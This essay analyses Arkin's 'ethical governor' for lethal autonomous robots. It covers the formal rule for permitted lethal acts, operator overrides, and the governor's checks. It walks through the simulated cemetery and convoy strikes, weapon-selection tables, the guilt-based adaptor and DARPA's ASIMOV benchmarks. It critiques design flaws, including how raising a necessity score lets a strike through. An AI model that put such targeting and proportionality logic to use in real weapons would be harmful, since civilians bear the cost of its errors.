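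The design also lets operators override the governor's decision during a mission. One operator can stop the robot from firing. Two people must separately authorize an attack that the governor has forbidden, after the operator has read an explanation of each rule it would break. The software then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. With such an override, the robot becomes an extension of the soldier, and the operators take full responsibility. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave out the option to force an attack, so that the system could only err toward not firing.

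The team tested the prototype by having an experimenter play a naive user on two missions based on real events, and it displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The program worked in these tests, but the team was still investigating whether operators would read the screens carefully or make better decisions because of them.

Sparrow asked whether anyone could fairly be held responsible for a robot's killings. Whether the operator's acceptance of responsibility answers him depends on what went wrong. If two officers override the governor and kill civilians, they are plainly responsible, but Sparrow never objected to robots under human control. If someone wrote a bad rule, the records should help investigators find the author, and blaming a careless author is fair. The hard case is a robot with good rules that mistakes a civilian for a combatant. Nobody intended the death or could have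 foreseen it, and the operator's typed name doesn't change that, though it gives a court someone to charge. Arkin's team kept opaque machine learning out of the ethical components, but a robot would probably need it to recognize people, so the operator is least able to predict this kind of error.

Even so, Sparrow's conclusion may be too strong. It is fair to hold people responsible for risks they knowingly take, and an officer who fires artillery near a village can still be blamed even though nobody could predict where each shell would land. The same could apply to an officer who sends out a robot knowing how often it mistakes civilians for combatants. The advisor would then have to tell the operator the robot's error rate in conditions like those of the mission. The 2009 prototype shows the operator the rules, the news cases and the mission's history, but not this error rate.

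## When the 2007 report lets a robot use lethal force

After the operator accepts responsibility for a mission, the robot's software must still decide whether each attack is lawful. Arkin's 2007 report defines a permitted lethal act in mathematical notation. Under this definition, the robot may kill only when no rule forbids the act and some rule requires it. The ethical governor, which the team programmed in 2009, applies the definition to each attack the rest of the software proposes.

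### The formal definition

In Arkin's notation, a behavior β maps a stimulus s to a response r, such as a turn or a shot:

β(s) = r, where s = (p, λ)

Here p is the class of thing the robot has detected, such as "combatant", and λ is how certain the robot is of that classification. Each class has a threshold τ. If λ is below τ, the behavior does nothing, which is written as the null response, ∅. A robot runs several behaviors at once, and its software combines their responses into an overall response, ρ.

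The thresholds can change from mission to mission, and they should also differ between classes. A high threshold for combatants is cautious because the robot then fires only at targets it has identified with high confidence. The threshold for civilians should be lower, because it would be dangerous for the robot to leave a figure that was 40% likely to be a civilian out of its estimate of the harm.

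The set P contains every overall response the robot could make. Some of these are lethal, and the set of constraints, C, divides the lethal ones into ethical and unethical:

P_lethal = P_ethical ∪ P_unethical

P_permissible = P − P_unethical

The robot may do anything except commit a lethal act that breaks the rules. "Ethical" means only that the act is consistent with C. Every nonlethal act is permissible by definition, even one that does serious harm, such as blocking the road to a hospital.

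The constraints are either prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, or obligations, which come from the rules of engagement alone. A lethal response is ethical only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It violates no prohibition.
- At least one obligation requires it.

The second condition, that the robot must be obligated to use lethal force, is the more unusual one. Soldiers are often allowed to shoot without being required to, but the robot has no such discretion. If its orders don't cover a situation, it has no obligation and so can't use lethal force. This is a sensible default for a machine that will face situations its programmers didn't anticipate.

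The second condition restrains the robot more when its obligations are written narrowly. One obligation in the 2009 prototype, "Enemy convoys must be engaged", covers every convoy the robot identifies as hostile. If an obligation applies and the attack passes the other checks, the robot attacks, even where a soldier might let the enemy go.

### Why the design counts casualties only at the end

A utilitarian judges an act by adding up its good and bad consequences for everyone. Arkin rejected this as the overall basis for the robot's decisions because it doesn't protect individual rights. It could justify bombing a family if that would shorten a war by enough. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the advantage, so prohibitions that the robot can't weigh against benefits suit them better.

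Judging proportionality means weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, which can't be done with a list of forbidden acts. At this stage, the software therefore counts expected casualties and damage, as a utilitarian would. The prohibitions still apply, so a large military advantage can't justify bombing a hospital.

The design also uses the count to apply the principle of double intention. The older doctrine of double effect allows an attacker to cause civilian deaths that are foreseen but not intended, if they are proportionate. The philosopher Michael Walzer thought this too lenient, since an attacker can avoid intending deaths without trying to prevent them. He required a second intention, to reduce civilian deaths as far as possible, even at some risk to the attacker's own side. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner argue in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that the software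 applies this principle by examining more options than a typical soldier would.

### The governor's checks

Arkin named the governor after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. It works with constraints in a standard format. Each constraint has a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin, a short and a long description for human readers, a class such as discrimination or proportionality, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical formula. The prohibition that protects cultural landmarks, for example, has this formula:

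TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

The robot keeps the laws of war in long-term memory, and changing them requires permission from two people. It keeps the rules of engagement in short-term memory because they apply to one mission.

When the behaviors propose a lethal act, the governor first turns the sensor data and mission details into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". It then makes its checks in this order:

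1. **Authority.** The robot must have authorization to use lethal force, the attack must serve a military necessity, and an operator must have accepted responsibility.
2. **Discrimination.** The robot must be certain enough of what the target is. If it isn't, the design allows it to maneuver for a better look.
3. **Prohibitions.** Every active prohibition must be false. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot treats it as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
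4. **Obligations.** At least one active obligation must be true.
5. **Proportionality.** The software searches for a weapon and a release position that would keep the collateral damage within the limit for this target.

If any check fails, the governor blocks the attack and the robot carries on with its mission. If a prohibition caused the block, the governor also reports it to the planning layer, so the robot or its commander can look for an alternative. The governor repeats the whole process each time the behaviors generate a response, because a lawful target can become unlawful within seconds.

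Besides the governor, the 2007 design restrains the robot through ethical behavioral control, which builds the constraints into the individual behaviors so that they don't propose unlawful attacks to begin with.

### The gathering in the cemetery

The team tested the governor with a simulated drone on a "hunter-killer" mission over two kill zones, the areas where its orders allowed attacks. To give the governor something to block, they programmed the drone to propose an attack on every enemy it identified. They set the targets' military necessity at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

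In the first scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. It identifies them with confidence, and its behaviors propose an attack. The governor records that the target is identified, inside the kill zone and near a cultural landmark, since the software classes the cemetery as one. The prohibition on attacking cultural property therefore applies, and the governor blocks the attack at the third check, before counting casualties.

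Arkin and colleagues modeled this scenario loosely on a real event in July 2006, when an American drone photographed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan and US forces did not attack them. Arkin's 2007 report also used this event as a scenario. Another scenario in the report came from a 2003 video of an American Apache helicopter crew in Iraq killing three men, the last of them after he was wounded. Others involved a guard robot on the Korean border and a sniper in a city.

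The Apache case is more relevant than the funeral case to Arkin's claim that robots could behave better than soldiers. At the funeral, the humans held their fire without any governor, so the software only reproduced their decision. The Apache crew shot a wounded man, and a robot that followed the third check would have spared him if it had been able to recognize from the air, at night, that he was wounded.

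### The convoy and the taxi

In the second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital just to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack as a whole, and the obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, so the decision depends on proportionality.

The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The team gave these weapons hypothetical effects against a small convoy:

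| Weapon | Effectiveness | Combatant casualties within | Civilian casualties within | Structural damage within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |

The software starts with the most effective weapon, the bomb, and tries different release positions. It rejects any that would damage the hospital, because a prohibition forbids it, or the apartment building, because too many people would die. By these figures, the bomb can land well away from the convoy and its blast will still hit it, so the software finds a position that spares both buildings, but the people in the taxi may die.

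A table sets the limit on acceptable collateral damage for each level of military necessity. These values are also hypothetical.

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The possible deaths in the taxi count as low damage, which is permissible at level 2, so the governor allows the attack.

At level 1, the table would have ruled out the bomb in this position. The software would then have moved on to the Hellfire, which harms civilians only within 20 feet. If the taxi was further away, the drone could have attacked the convoy without endangering the taxi's occupants. One extra point of military necessity therefore allowed the drone to use a bigger weapon that put them at risk.

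This is a flaw in how the prototype applies double intention. The software looks for the least harmful position for one weapon and tries a less powerful weapon only if the harm is above the limit, so it never compares the bomb with the missiles. If each Hellfire independently has a 20% chance of success, firing all four gives a 59% chance. A commander might still prefer the bomb's 90%, but an attacker trying to minimize civilian deaths should at least consider the missiles. The flaw would be easy to fix by having the software calculate the harm for every weapon before choosing one.

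The table is a bigger problem, because it depends on the moral judgments that make proportionality hard. Someone has to decide how many deaths count as "low" and which targets get a necessity score of 2. At level 5, the table permits even high damage and sets no upper limit. The software would still look for a less harmful position, but it could not reject an attack as disproportionate. An officer who wanted a strike approved could raise the target's necessity score.

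### What happens after a mistake

The governor relies on estimates, and the ethical adaptor handles cases where they are wrong. After each attack, the robot compares the actual damage with its prediction. If the damage is worse, the adaptor adds points to a variable called guilt, which can only rise during a mission. As guilt passes successive thresholds, the adaptor switches off the most destructive weapons first and finally all of them. The robot can still do reconnaissance, but it can't attack again until humans have reviewed what happened or the operator overrides the adaptor. Arkin reports that 49% of respondents to the project's survey thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot.

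Arkin and colleagues describe a simulated run in which a robotic helicopter expects no civilian harm from a bomb but kills two civilians and damages a building. With a maximum guilt of 100, they calculate:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The factor of 0.75 reflects a mission of medium importance. The two deaths add one point each, underestimating civilian casualties adds 50, and underestimating structural damage adds 25. The result is high enough to switch off the bombs. The helicopter then attacks a second target with a missile, kills more civilians than predicted and loses the use of all its weapons.

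Nearly all of this guilt comes from the wrong predictions. If the robot had correctly predicted the two deaths and the necessity table had allowed them, the deaths would have added at most 1.5 points. That makes sense for a device that detects bad estimates, but it is far from what people mean by guilt. A single friendly casualty has infinite weight and disarms the robot immediately. Arkin and colleagues stress that the weights are arbitrary placeholders, but these weights still fit poorly with a project whose main moral argument was about protecting civilians.

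### What the simulations tested

In the scenarios, the governor worked as intended. It blocked the attack that broke a rule and moved the bomb away from the hospital and the apartment building. This is useful evidence that software can apply written limits to a weapon, but the simulation left out the hardest parts of the job.

The most important omission is target recognition. The simulation supplied the drone with the information that the people at the funeral were enemy soldiers and the vehicle to the south was a taxi. At a real funeral, many mourners would probably be civilians, and robots could not yet reliably tell civilians from fighters. The team reported no error rates for the governor, and rates from a simulation that supplies correct identifications would be a poor guide to its performance on a real battlefield.

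Better recognition would only partly solve the problem, because the governor discards the robot's uncertainty too early. Once λ passes the threshold, the governor treats "target discriminated" as true and counts everyone in the target as an enemy when it estimates casualties. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that a truck with ten people in it is hostile. The 5% chance that all ten are civilians amounts to an average of half a civilian death per attack, which the governor leaves out of the expected harm. A better design would include the risk of misidentification in the proportionality check.

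The results also depend on how the programmers phrase the rules. The rule about cultural property applies whenever the target is close to a landmark, so the funeral was off limits whichever weapon the drone used. For the hospital, the governor rejected only the release positions that would damage it, so the convoy remained a target even though it was close by. If the programmers had written the hospital rule like the landmark rule, the governor would have blocked the attack on the convoy at the third check. Both are defensible readings of the duty to protect hospitals, and the software cannot determine which is right.

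The prototype used a simpler logic than Arkin had planned. The 2007 report proposed deontic logic, which has special operators for obligation and permission and can be used to reason about conflicts between duties. The 2009 program used propositional logic, which only combines true-or-false statements with words such as "and" and "not". It labeled each rule as a prohibition or an obligation and always checked the prohibitions first. Arkin and colleagues defend a simpler logic on the grounds that the laws of war and rules of engagement are fairly clear about what they require and forbid, although they describe it as first-order predicate logic, which is more expressive than propositional logic. Their defense is reasonable for a rule about kill zones but weaker for proportionality, where the legal standard is only that the harm must not be "excessive" and the prototype needed the necessity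 table to define that word.

Finally, the definition applies to one response at a time. A robot could close one road after another until the only way out of a town led through a minefield, and each closure would count as nonlethal. Arkin left such sequences for later work.

### Later work on testing

DARPA has since started to fund ways to measure how well autonomous weapons follow ethical norms. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts under a program called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, or ASIMOV. The program aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a use of autonomy is and how ready a system is to handle it. DARPA also asked for a prototype evaluation system in its call for proposals. ASIMOV would assess a weapon's behavior, whereas the governor intervenes during an attack.

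A team from Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales won one of the contracts (Arizona State University, *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, 2025). Another went to the company CoVar. According to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, the two-phase program lasts 24 months, and its benchmarks could help military leaders in much the same way as Technology Readiness Levels, a widely used scale of how mature a technology is. Duality AI (2025), which makes simulation software, announced in May 2025 that it would work with CoVar and a second team, Kitware. These announcements describe plans and include no test results.

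A benchmark like this could improve on the 2009 demonstrations if people other than the governor's designers wrote the scenarios and the system had to identify the targets itself. The cemetery would probably be an easy case, because one clear rule settles it. The convoy would be harder to score, because the people writing the benchmark would first have to agree on how much risk to the people in the taxi is acceptable.
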